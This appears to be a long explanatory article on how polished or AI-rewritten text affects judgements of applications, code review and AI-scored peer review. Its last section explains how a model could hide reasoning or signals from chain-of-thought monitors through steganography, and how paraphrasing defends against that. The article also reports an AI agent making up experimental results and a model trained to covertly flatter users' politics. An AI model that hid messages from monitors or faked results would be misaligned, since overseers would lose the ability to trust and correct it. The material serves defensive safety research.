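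Experiments by Cowgill and colleagues found a more encouraging result for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT made evaluators less accurate overall but more accurate about these applicants, presumably because clumsy English had been hiding how good some of them were. Greater accuracy helps the strong applicants in this group and exposes the weak ones, which is what a fair reviewer would want.

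Reviewers who can no longer rely on prose may turn to something less fair. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. Neither they nor the task force measured whether editors have begun to do so, but employers on Freelancer did rely more on reputation when choosing whom to contact. A freelancer's track record differs from status because good reviews are earned by doing good work, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't had a first job.

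Galdin and Silbert's estimates give a rough idea of how much newcomers have lost. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an equally able one who had never been hired. A letter one standard deviation better than average was worth $26, which offset about 30% of that gap. At its 2024 value of $15, it would offset about 17% of the same gap.

But when the researchers removed letters from the simulation, hiring rates changed much less for newcomers and established workers as groups than for strong and weak workers. Strong workers in every group lost the most, since they could no longer stand out from the rest of their group. Strong newcomers are probably the worst off, because they have no other evidence of their ability.

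Many of them are the same people who gain from better English. A talented researcher at a little-known university in Vietnam no longer has to worry that a referee will hold her grammar against her. But her careful prose doesn't set her apart, and the referee may look at the university's name instead. She benefits if the referee reads the methods closely, but may be worse off if the referee has ten other papers to get through that week.

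Employers on Freelancer may also find it unusually easy to replace the cover letter, because they can see reviews of a worker's past jobs. Cui and colleagues note that first-time jobseekers and university applicants may have no such record. If an admissions officer stops trusting the essay, many 18-year-olds have only their grades, a reference and the name of their school left to show.

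## Reviewing code that looks clean

Code review consists mostly of reading, even though reviewers can run the code and, unlike admissions officers judging essays, don't have to rely on how it looks. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request, which shows the added and deleted lines. One or more colleagues read it, comment, and then approve it or ask for changes. Automated tests usually run too, but they check only the cases that somebody thought to include.

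Code reviewers spend much of their effort on tidiness. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites research in which only about 15% of the changes made in code review affected what the program does. The rest improved the code's structure or documentation.

Programmers call the surface features that worry them "code smells". Examples are duplicated code, unexplained numbers, badly named functions, needless complexity, a style that doesn't match the rest of the file, and stale comments, which describe what the code used to do. In one of the files that Khojah and colleagues used, a function converts Celsius to kelvin, but its description mentions Fahrenheit. This does no harm by itself, because the computer ignores the description. But it suggests that somebody copied the function from another one and may have forgotten to change something that matters.

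### Evidence that odd-looking code has more bugs

Before chatbots, researchers found that strange-looking code really was more likely to be wrong. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, used simple statistical language models to measure how predictable each line was in ten Java projects. For a line of N tokens (names, numbers and symbols), the score was:

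surprise = −(1/N) × sum of log₂(probability of each token, given the code around it)

Each extra bit of surprise means the tokens were, on average, half as likely. The researchers counted a line as buggy if programmers had replaced it in one of 8,296 bug fixes. Buggy lines scored about 0.8 bits higher than other lines, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. In fixes that replaced only one or two lines of a file, the difference was about 1.7 bits, or 0.56 standard deviations, probably because larger fixes also replace lines that weren't at fault.

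Fixing a bug usually made the code more predictable. In one project, a programmer had called the method "setSuccess", although the same file used "trySuccess" three times. Correcting the name reduced the line's average surprise from 5.96 bits per token to 1.34, as if each token had become about 25 times as likely. A reviewer with time to read only 5% of the code would have done more than twice as well choosing lines by an adjusted version of this score as choosing them at random.

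Some bugs looked normal, however. In another case, a programmer copied a line about "maxChunkSize" and forgot to change the name to "maxHeaderSize". The project already contained the copied line, so the model scored the buggy line as ordinary and the correct version as 5.75 bits more unusual.

The link between unusual code and defects may also be weaker than these results suggest. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) measured it in several hundred thousand human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and found a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.06 after allowing for length. But they hid the names in the code before scoring how unusual it was, so their measure would have missed the "setSuccess" mistake. They also counted warnings from automated checking tools instead of bugs that programmers had fixed.

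### An off-by-one error that survives a tidy-up

In this invented example, a programmer needs the total rainfall over the last few days and writes:

```python
# rain for last 7 days
def calc2(lst, n):
    tot = 0
    i = len(lst) - n + 1  # +1?? total looked too big without it
    while i < len(lst):
        tot = tot + lst[i]
        i = i + 1
    return tot
```

The "+ 1" is a mistake. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so with four daily readings and a three-day period, the sum should start at position 1. This function starts at position 2 and leaves out a day. The programmer asks an AI tool to clean up the function and gets back:

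```python
def total_recent_rainfall(daily_rainfall_mm, days):
    """Return the total rainfall in mm over the last `days` days."""
    start = len(daily_rainfall_mm) - days + 1
    return sum(daily_rainfall_mm[start:])
```

For any period that the readings cover, both versions return the same wrong total. But the rewrite removed several reasons to look closely. The name "calc2" suggested a hurried copy of something else. The comment about seven days was stale, since the function accepts any number of days. The loop did by hand what Python's built-in "sum" does. Most importantly, the "+ 1" now looks deliberate. In the original, question marks like those in the junior doctor's note showed that the programmer had added it without understanding why.

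A simple test still catches the error:

```python
assert total_recent_rainfall([5, 1, 2, 4], 3) == 7
```

The function returns 6, so the test fails. A test with the readings 5, 0, 2 and 4 would pass, because the missing day was dry. A tool that wrote the test by running the function and recording the answer would record 6 as correct.

The tidy version also helps a careful reviewer. It makes clear what the function should do and leaves only one line of arithmetic to check. Anyone who tries a period of one day will see that the total is zero no matter how much rain fell.

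A good current model would probably notice and fix a mistake this simple. It's less likely to notice one that depends on facts outside the function, such as whether the last reading in the list covers a full day.

### How AI-written code goes wrong

When AI writes the code from scratch, there may never have been a "calc2" or a row of question marks, so reviewers need to know whether their old warning signs still work. Improta and colleagues took 787,562 human-written functions, had three AI models write each one from its description, and ran automated checking tools on all the versions. The table shows how many times some of the tools' warnings appeared.

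| Warning | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: function ignores one of its inputs | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| Python: outsiders might be able to run system commands | 2,200 | 13,400 | 10,900 | 7,300 |
| Java: debugging code left in | 1,900 | 5,700 | 17,500 | 4,700 |
| C: data might overflow its allotted memory | 29,200 | 22,500 | 16,800 | 14,200 |

The AI code was better in some ways. In C, for instance, it had fewer of the memory errors common in human code. But its mix of faults was different, and two of the signs reviewers used to rely on could mislead them.

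Reviewers tend to worry about long, tangled functions. The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches, so they scored better on a standard maintainability formula. Improta and colleagues think they were short partly because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. If so, a function that reassures a reviewer because it is short may be incomplete.

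Unusual code was also a poor guide to defects. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the link was reversed in Python, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.14, so their most predictable functions had slightly more warnings. These models often repeated the same faults in standard-looking code. The correlations are small, but a reviewer who skips the ordinary-looking parts of such code might skip the parts with more defects.

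All these models are now old, and the OpenAI model that wrote the Python and Java was GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions. Its Python and Java versions were nearly as long as the human ones, and its code triggered 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human code. But the tools still found at least one possible vulnerability in 30% of its functions, compared with 23% of the human ones. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers had picked functions where at least two of the older models made the same kind of mistake.

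The checking tools can't detect whether a function matches its description. The tidied rainfall function uses all its inputs and has no leftover debugging code, so it would probably pass without a warning.

### Whether clean code gets a lighter review

Many programmers think that reviewers miss more faults in code that looks clean. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labeled the claims in each one, and the researchers used them to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. One of its propositions is that people review plausible-looking code less deeply and therefore find fewer of its faults. In the words of one source, "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs".

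This is a hypothesis drawn from online writing, and the researchers say nobody has validated it. The 3,100 "opinions" are documents, some of which may be AI-written, and some of the others come from companies that sell review tools. The theory also includes an opposing effect, in which reviewers who are suspicious of AI code read it more closely.

An eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence. Errors in the logic made no difference to how long people spent reviewing code, but people spent less time looking at code with less nesting (fewer conditions inside other conditions). So review time seemed to depend more on how hard the code was to read than on whether it was right. People may have checked clean code less, or just understood it sooner.

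Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, and all of them passed the relevant tests. Of the 372 explanations the researchers analyzed, about 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand, including its comments and structure. When participants rated their understanding of one fix a point higher than the other on a five-point scale, their odds of choosing it were about 2.5 times as high.

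Readability therefore affected people's choices, but they still rejected readable fixes that they thought didn't remove the flaw. It's also reasonable to prefer the clearer of two fixes that both seem to work. The experiment would be more informative about missed faults if the more readable fix in each pair had been subtly wrong.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the best evidence against the proposition, an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A tool that simplifies code might therefore help reviewers catch mistakes.

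But a tool can give a complicated function good names, neat spacing and a confident description without simplifying its logic. That seems more dangerous than the rainfall rewrite, which at least made the arithmetic easier to check.

### What reviewers do when they know AI was involved

Like Atlassian's "Early Draft" label, a note that AI wrote some code may prompt people to look harder. Khojah and colleagues tested this with 32 software practitioners, who reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some parts as the work of an invented AI tool. They varied which parts they labeled, so some participants saw the same lines with the label and others saw them without it.

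People looked at the labeled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that otherwise took 15 seconds. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference for very short passages.

Many participants said they read the labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements don't confirm this. People who read closely move their eyes in shorter jumps, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. The extra time may still have helped participants find the faults planted in the files, but the researchers didn't measure how many each person found.

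The label also changed what some people looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they judged AI-labeled code by different criteria. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on the logic, while those who trusted it more expected few logical errors and looked at readability and consistency instead. A more trusting reviewer could inspect the names and layout of the tidied rainfall function, find nothing wrong and approve it.

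Labels can also change how reviewers interpret strange code. One game developer told the researchers that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, since somebody went to the effort of writing it, but that the same code from an AI would immediately look suspicious.

In surveys, reviewers say they are much stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

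| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
| Would approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41% | 24% |
| Would approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Would run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52% | 65% |

The respondents also seem aware that clean code can be wrong. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 41% mentioned that AI misses the project's wider context.

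The eye-tracking study showed that people don't always do what they say in surveys. Experiments with labels have given mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked more, and performed better on some measures, when they knew that the code was AI-generated. But in Singh and colleagues' experiment, the label had no clear effect on which revisions developers accepted. Iannone and colleagues told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, which reflects prejudice against AI rather than careful review.

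GitHub records suggest that people have become more careful about reviewing AI-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. But often the only person who looked at a change was the developer who had asked the AI for it. AI-written changes got either more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the researchers counted that developer as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

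Reviewers may be willing to take care but not know where it is needed. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held a workshop where 17 practitioners listed 64 problems with reviewing AI-written changes that cover several files. They sorted the problems into four groups and voted on which were easy, annoying or dangerous. Of the 17 votes for "dangerous", 12 went to problems of trust, 5 to lack of control and none to the quality of the code. One complaint was that an AI presents every part of a change in the same way, even if its confidence varied widely between parts.

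The researchers then worked with seven of the participants to design a review tool that starts with an overview, moves to single files and ends with short passages. It marks the risk of each file and line, which would give reviewers some of the warning they used to get from clumsy names and comments that expressed worry. In a follow-up survey of 43 practitioners, which excluded another 54 responses that appeared to be AI-generated, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. The respondents had watched an animation of the tool but hadn't used it, so nobody knows whether the marks would point to the real faults.

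### Human code that AI has tidied

Almost all this evidence concerns code that AI wrote or that reviewers believed it wrote. There is much less on human code that AI has rewritten, as in the rainfall example. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) comes closest. It surveyed reviewers about changes that had already passed automated checks, asking how willing they would be to accept such a change without further explanation if a person had made it and if an AI had.

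Reviewers were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones for all eight kinds of change, and the gap was largest for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 146 people rated the AI change lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For adding tests, the figures were 81 and 39. These numbers overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. They also measure how cautious people say they are, which may not match how many mistakes they catch.

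The caution makes sense, since a refactoring tool can break working code. But reviewers can apply it only if they know AI was involved, and they may not be able to tell when a programmer has a chatbot tidy a function and submits it under their own name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' finding that developers were unreliable at recognizing AI-generated code without help.

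Human code that AI has tidied may get an easier review than code written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, because it looks as clean as AI code but reviewers trust it as they would a colleague's work. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents said they sometimes rely on a human author's reasoning when checking difficult logic, while only 15% said they would trust AI output because it had passed the tests.

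Reviewers of tidied code do have the advantage of being able to question someone who knows its history. The programmer who wrote the rainfall function would readily admit that the "+ 1" was a guess. Most reviewers of the original would have asked about it because of the question marks. A reviewer who sees only the tidy version would have to work out unprompted that the "+ 1" was worth asking about.

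## Whether AI reviewers are swayed by style

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or fall behind, so it could check every line of a program, including the "+ 1". This makes automated review a popular answer to polished but weak work, particularly in science, where submissions are growing faster than the number of referees. But if polish also sways AI reviewers, they will approve the same weak papers faster.

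Researchers usually have a language model score a paper by giving it the text and instructions like those for human referees. The model returns comments and a score, often from 1 to 10, and the score varies from run to run. *Style over Substance?*, an October 2026 study, had six models review each of ten papers ten times. Scores for a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One review can't reveal a style effect of a few tenths of a point, so researchers have to average over many papers.

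### Complex abstracts and ChatGPT's scores

The simplest test is to check whether scores rise with some feature of the prose. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, did this for 99,277 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract. The researchers then measured how hard the abstract was to read, using a formula closely related to Flesch's.

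Abstracts that were harder to read tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subject areas. Expert scores rose with reading difficulty in only 9, and usually by less. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, reading difficulty had a correlation of 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with experts' scores.

The expert scores are weak, however. The assessment's organizers destroyed the scores for individual articles, so the researchers gave each article its department's average, which blurs any link between score and writing. For the smaller samples, they used Thelwall's own estimates of quality. The study also didn't test cause and effect. Abstracts with long words may describe more technical research, and ChatGPT may be responding to the research rather than the wording.

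### The same findings with more or less confidence

To isolate the effect of style, *Style over Substance?* had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers in several styles, with instructions to preserve every claim, number and citation. The papers had been submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, where half were accepted and half rejected. One style was confident, with 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words, and another was tentative, with 13.6. The originals had 1.5. Six AI reviewers scored each version without seeing the other versions.

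| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Tentative version scored higher | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: tentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
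| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models favored the confident versions. If a paper needed 4.5 points for acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their tentative one.

Some of this preference may be fair, because writing that a method "appears to" work is a weaker claim than writing that it works, and the tentative versions hedged about nine times as often as the originals. The reviewers also had an instruction not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt, but removing it made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference.

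Heavy hedging lowered scores more than confidence raised them. All six models scored the tentative versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about 0.1 points. Adding extra hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three models tested. A tool that deletes hedges would therefore do little for a paper that has few, but it could raise scores much more for a paper that was heavily hedged, perhaps because its evidence was poor.

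The same study found no clear preference for native-sounding English. The test could have detected one, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to give substantial weight to style, it scored the native-sounding version higher for 44% of papers and the other version higher for 10%. With the normal instructions, four of the six models rated the native-sounding versions as clearer, but this didn't carry over to their overall scores.

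### Paper laundering

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "paper laundering" for automatic rewriting that raises the score AI reviewers give a paper without improving the science. They had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers with no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

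Some of the rewriting added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so part of the gain in score may have come from false content rather than style. The rewritten papers also contained more hedges than the originals, so hedging doesn't always lower a score. Its effect may depend on how many hedges there are and what they qualify.

Studies of lighter rewriting found smaller or less reliable gains. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. In one test in *Review Arcade* (2026), the rewriting model could make only superficial edits. After ten rounds, scores had risen for 36% of papers and fallen for 22%. Scores vary enough between runs that some of those changes would have happened without any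 editing.

Li, Gu and colleagues also had an AI agent write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ones. The agent made up its results instead of running experiments. Even so, three AI reviewers scored its papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher, on average, than the real ones. The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs where the AI paper led by the most. People preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time.

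Those 15 pairs can't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree in general, because the researchers picked them for their large gaps. The AI papers also contained different ideas, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. But automated review is supposed to catch well-written papers with little substance, and the AI reviewers failed to catch papers that were close to that.

### How style compares with real faults

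Real faults seem to lower scores only a little, so a gain of half a point matters more than it otherwise would. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper. Three Claude models then reviewed the papers. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, that drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

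The 90% figure may overstate how often the reviewers noticed an error, since it includes reviews that simply repeated a wrong number in their summary. The low penalty is partly defensible because the correct values were still elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer could treat the wrong ones as typos. The reviewers' scoring is harder to defend in the test where the researchers deleted the experiments section and every table. Claude Opus 5.5 took off about 6 points, Sonnet 5.5 took off about 2.5, and Haiku 5.5 took off nothing.

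On the same 100-point scale, scores for the confident and tentative versions in *Style over Substance?* differ by about 2 to 9 points, depending on the reviewer. Changing a paper's tone seems to move AI scores about as much as removing all its evidence, mainly because removing the evidence moves them so little. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different kinds of score.

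Real improvements also have modest effects on scores. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a model revise low-scoring human papers in response to reviews, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points, about as much as they had from polishing. Some of that rise may not be due to the revisions, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second review anyway. People who checked a sample found that the revisions had addressed 81 of 174 problems that rewriting could fix. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compared first drafts of conference papers with the final versions. In each of two model families, only the larger model scored the final versions higher.

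AI scores do contain some information about quality. Baumann and colleagues studied real ICLR 2026 reviews, about a fifth of which were AI-written. Using the average AI score to tell an accepted paper from a rejected one would be right about 71% of the time, compared with about 82% for the average human score, though the human average usually combined more reviews. But Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that the models tended to overrate the weaker submissions, the ones a journal most needs to catch. Most of the models also criticized unclear writing less often than human referees did, so an editor reading their comments might not guess that style had affected the score.

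### Whether instructions and better procedures help

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in math, programming and essay writing. They then made versions of each answer with grammar errors, casual language or non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

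For math and programming, the rewording made almost no difference. For essays, it cost the following:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The instruction didn't remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but we can't tell, because the researchers didn't grade the essays without the instruction. The test used only 20 essays, both models are old, and a casual rewrite may weaken an essay's argument as well as change its tone. The contrast between subjects is more useful. A grader that can check whether x = 4 has less reason to rely on how the answer sounds.

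In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four models strongly preferred the formatted answer. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

Soumik also tested remedies on a separate set of answers that people had already compared. The most successful one made the model score each answer on fixed criteria, reason step by step, and judge the pair twice, reversing the order the second time. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be chance. These figures measure overall agreement, so they don't show that formatting influenced the models less.

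Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either, because a rewrite that impresses one will probably impress the others. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. Human referees are biased too, but in different ways, so their biases partly cancel out when an editor combines several reports.

Another idea is to extract a paper's claims and results and have the AI score those without the prose. No study found so far has tested this on papers. The extraction could also lose hedges, as summaries do.

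### Using AI to find faults instead of scoring

AI reviewers look more useful when people want a list of possible faults. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at AAAI 2026, another AI conference, that provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that people hadn't considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors. The survey recorded opinions rather than confirmed errors. In Litvak's test, the AI systems together missed only seven of 100 known errors.

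False alarms limit how far an editor can rely on such lists. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. But an editor can check a specific complaint, such as a total that doesn't match its table, much more easily than a score of 6.

Some checks don't depend on the prose. Nguyen and Bagci built one for papers written by AI agents. For each number, the agent writes a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw data. An ordinary program then reruns the code and compares the result with the text. In a sample of numbers that AI writers had added to papers, people found 16 errors by hand. The check caught 14 of them, including two that a pair of AI auditors had both missed.

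The researchers also planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an AI agent revise the papers. About three errors per paper remained without the check, and none remained when it ran automatically after every edit. Merely telling the agent that the check was available left almost as many errors as having no check.

This method needs the raw data, which referees often don't have, and it checks only numbers. It also can't show whether the code calculates what the sentence describes. One of the two errors it missed was a count of 14 data series, two of which were variants of others in the list. The code also counted 14, so the number passed.

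## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to remove hidden messages

AI safety researchers sometimes rewrite a text deliberately to remove its surface details, in case a model has hidden a message in them. Most other people who ask AI to rewrite a text want to keep its content, and they remove warning signs by accident.

The text being paraphrased is usually a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Models can solve many hard problems only if they write down the steps, much as most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. This makes the chain of thought useful to a monitor, which is a person or AI model that reads it to look for misbehavior. For example, a model planning a complicated theft of data might have to work out the plan in writing.

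Most sentences have several equally good wordings, and a model could in principle use its choice among them to record a step of its reasoning, then read that step back later. A monitor would miss the hidden reasoning because the text would look ordinary. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. Paraphrasing every sentence should destroy such a message, even if nobody knows it is there.

### Why a model might hide its reasoning

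In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) suggest how training could produce encoded reasoning by accident. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalize some of the reasoning steps behind those answers because they take up space or users dislike them. A model that needs those steps can then earn more reward by hiding them. A model that learns from its own attempts can find strategies like this that no human uses.

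To show that a model can hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views. The user's biography gave their year of birth and said whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to do a calculation to work out the user's politics. Models that answered directly agreed with the user 54% of the time, compared with 80% for models trained to hide the result of the calculation in their text. Adding similar text that contained no information didn't help, so the hidden result must have made the difference.

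A reader of these answers would have seen no sign that the model had inferred the user's politics. But even though the researchers had taught the model exactly what to do, it failed to learn the technique properly in two of the six training runs.

### Why a weaker model does the paraphrasing

A paraphraser that can read a hidden message might preserve it, either because the message looks like part of the content or because the paraphraser is also untrustworthy. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend paraphrasing with a model too weak to read the message. Such a model can still paraphrase the reasoning, since restating a solution is usually easier than finding one.

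They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's answers. At October 2023 prices, this added only about 5% to the cost, but it added about 50% to the waiting time because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

One version of the paraphraser received only the answer, while another also received the question and kept only what was relevant to it. The second version could have ignored the stronger model's answer and solved the problem itself, but this doesn't seem to have happened. On math questions, the paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality over GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also scored better than new reasoning that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint.

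Paraphrasing can stop encoded reasoning only if it happens while the strong model is still reasoning. The strong model writes a passage, the weak model paraphrases it, and the strong model continues from the paraphrase instead of its own words. The strong model can then use a hidden result only if it survives the paraphrase. If the weak model paraphrases only the finished text, the strong model has already used any hidden results.

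### How much of a hidden message survives

Roger and Greenblatt couldn't study encoded reasoning in the wild, because the models of 2023 didn't seem to do it. Earlier research had found that rewording a model's chain of thought made little difference to its answers. Instead, they wrote programs that hid messages in text, using methods that they expected to be stronger than anything current models would invent. If paraphrasing could defeat these programs, it should also defeat the models. The evaluation had four steps:

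1. A program answers a question and hides a random message in the answer.
2. The weaker model paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the message.
4. An AI judge scores the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

The last step is necessary because a paraphraser could otherwise remove every hidden message by returning no text. This step also keeps the hiding programs realistic, since training would tend to eliminate a method that made a model's answers noticeably worse.

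The researchers then estimated the capacity, which is how much information gets from the hider to the decoder on average:

C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Here C is the capacity in bits per answer, n is the length of the hidden message in bits, and f is the fraction of messages the decoder recovers perfectly. There are 2ⁿ possible messages, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them are wrong. The two subtracted terms add up to the uncertainty that remains after the decoder guesses.

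Suppose the message is 6 bits long, which allows 64 possible messages. If the decoder always recovers it, f is 1, both subtracted terms are zero, and the capacity is the full 6 bits. If the decoder recovers a quarter of the messages, the calculation is:

6 − 0.25 × log₂(4) − 0.75 × log₂(63/0.75) = 6 − 0.50 − 4.79 ≈ 0.7 bits

| Messages recovered perfectly | Capacity of a 6-bit message |
|---|---|
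| All | 6 bits |
| Half | 2.0 bits |
| A quarter | 0.7 bits |
| 1 in 64 (pure guessing) | 0 bits |

A quarter of 6 bits would be 1.5 bits, but the true figure is lower because the decoder doesn't know which quarter of its guesses are right. The formula also treats a message as completely scrambled even if the decoder gets five of the six bits right, so it can underestimate what gets through. The researchers tried two other ways of estimating capacity and concluded that the choice made little difference to their results.

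Before paraphrasing, some of the programs could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer, or under 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 English words, and 3 bits can pick out one of eight options.

Even if that rate held over an 8,000-word chain of thought, the total would be about 150 bits, or 19 characters of plain text, which is very little to reason with. But it may be enough for a signal. Roger and Greenblatt also worry about hidden communication between copies of a model, and one copy can use a single bit to tell another whether to go ahead with a plan. Paraphrasing at this strength is therefore a better defense against hidden reasoning than against hidden signals.

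The limit also depends on the models. The programs may have been better at hiding messages than real models, because they could use secret keys and other tools that a model might struggle to apply while writing. But future models might find subtler methods than the researchers did. And if all the models too weak to hide messages are also much weaker than the one doing the work, their paraphrases may lose too much of the reasoning.

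### What paraphrasing costs, and why code is harder

The evaluation used 256 open-ended instructions and 254 math questions. With paraphrasing, the judge preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to a reference answer 8% less often on the open-ended instructions. Paraphrasing made almost no difference on the math questions.

The math result is less reassuring than it seems, because the judge rated how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right. AI judges can be poor at telling good reasoning from good presentation.

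Roger and Greenblatt didn't test programs, which they expected to be harder to paraphrase. A weak model can usually tell that "large" and "big" mean the same thing, but it may need to understand the rest of a program to know whether it can swap two steps, since the second might depend on something the first changes. If it keeps the order, any message hidden there survives, and if it swaps the steps wrongly, the program breaks.

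The same problem arises when a strong model picks an unusual example to explain an idea. The paraphraser can reword the example but may not know enough to replace it with another. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase and setting coding standards that leave fewer optional choices. Such standards would reduce the room for hidden messages before the paraphraser starts.

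### Checking for suspicious text first

Some hiding methods put a large message in plain view, in a form that looks odd but might be part of the answer. Paraphrasing is a weak defense here, because the paraphraser has to notice that the odd part is irrelevant. Suppose the message contains n bits, and the decoder and the paraphraser each spot it a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The message gets through only when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is roughly:

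n × q × (1 − q)

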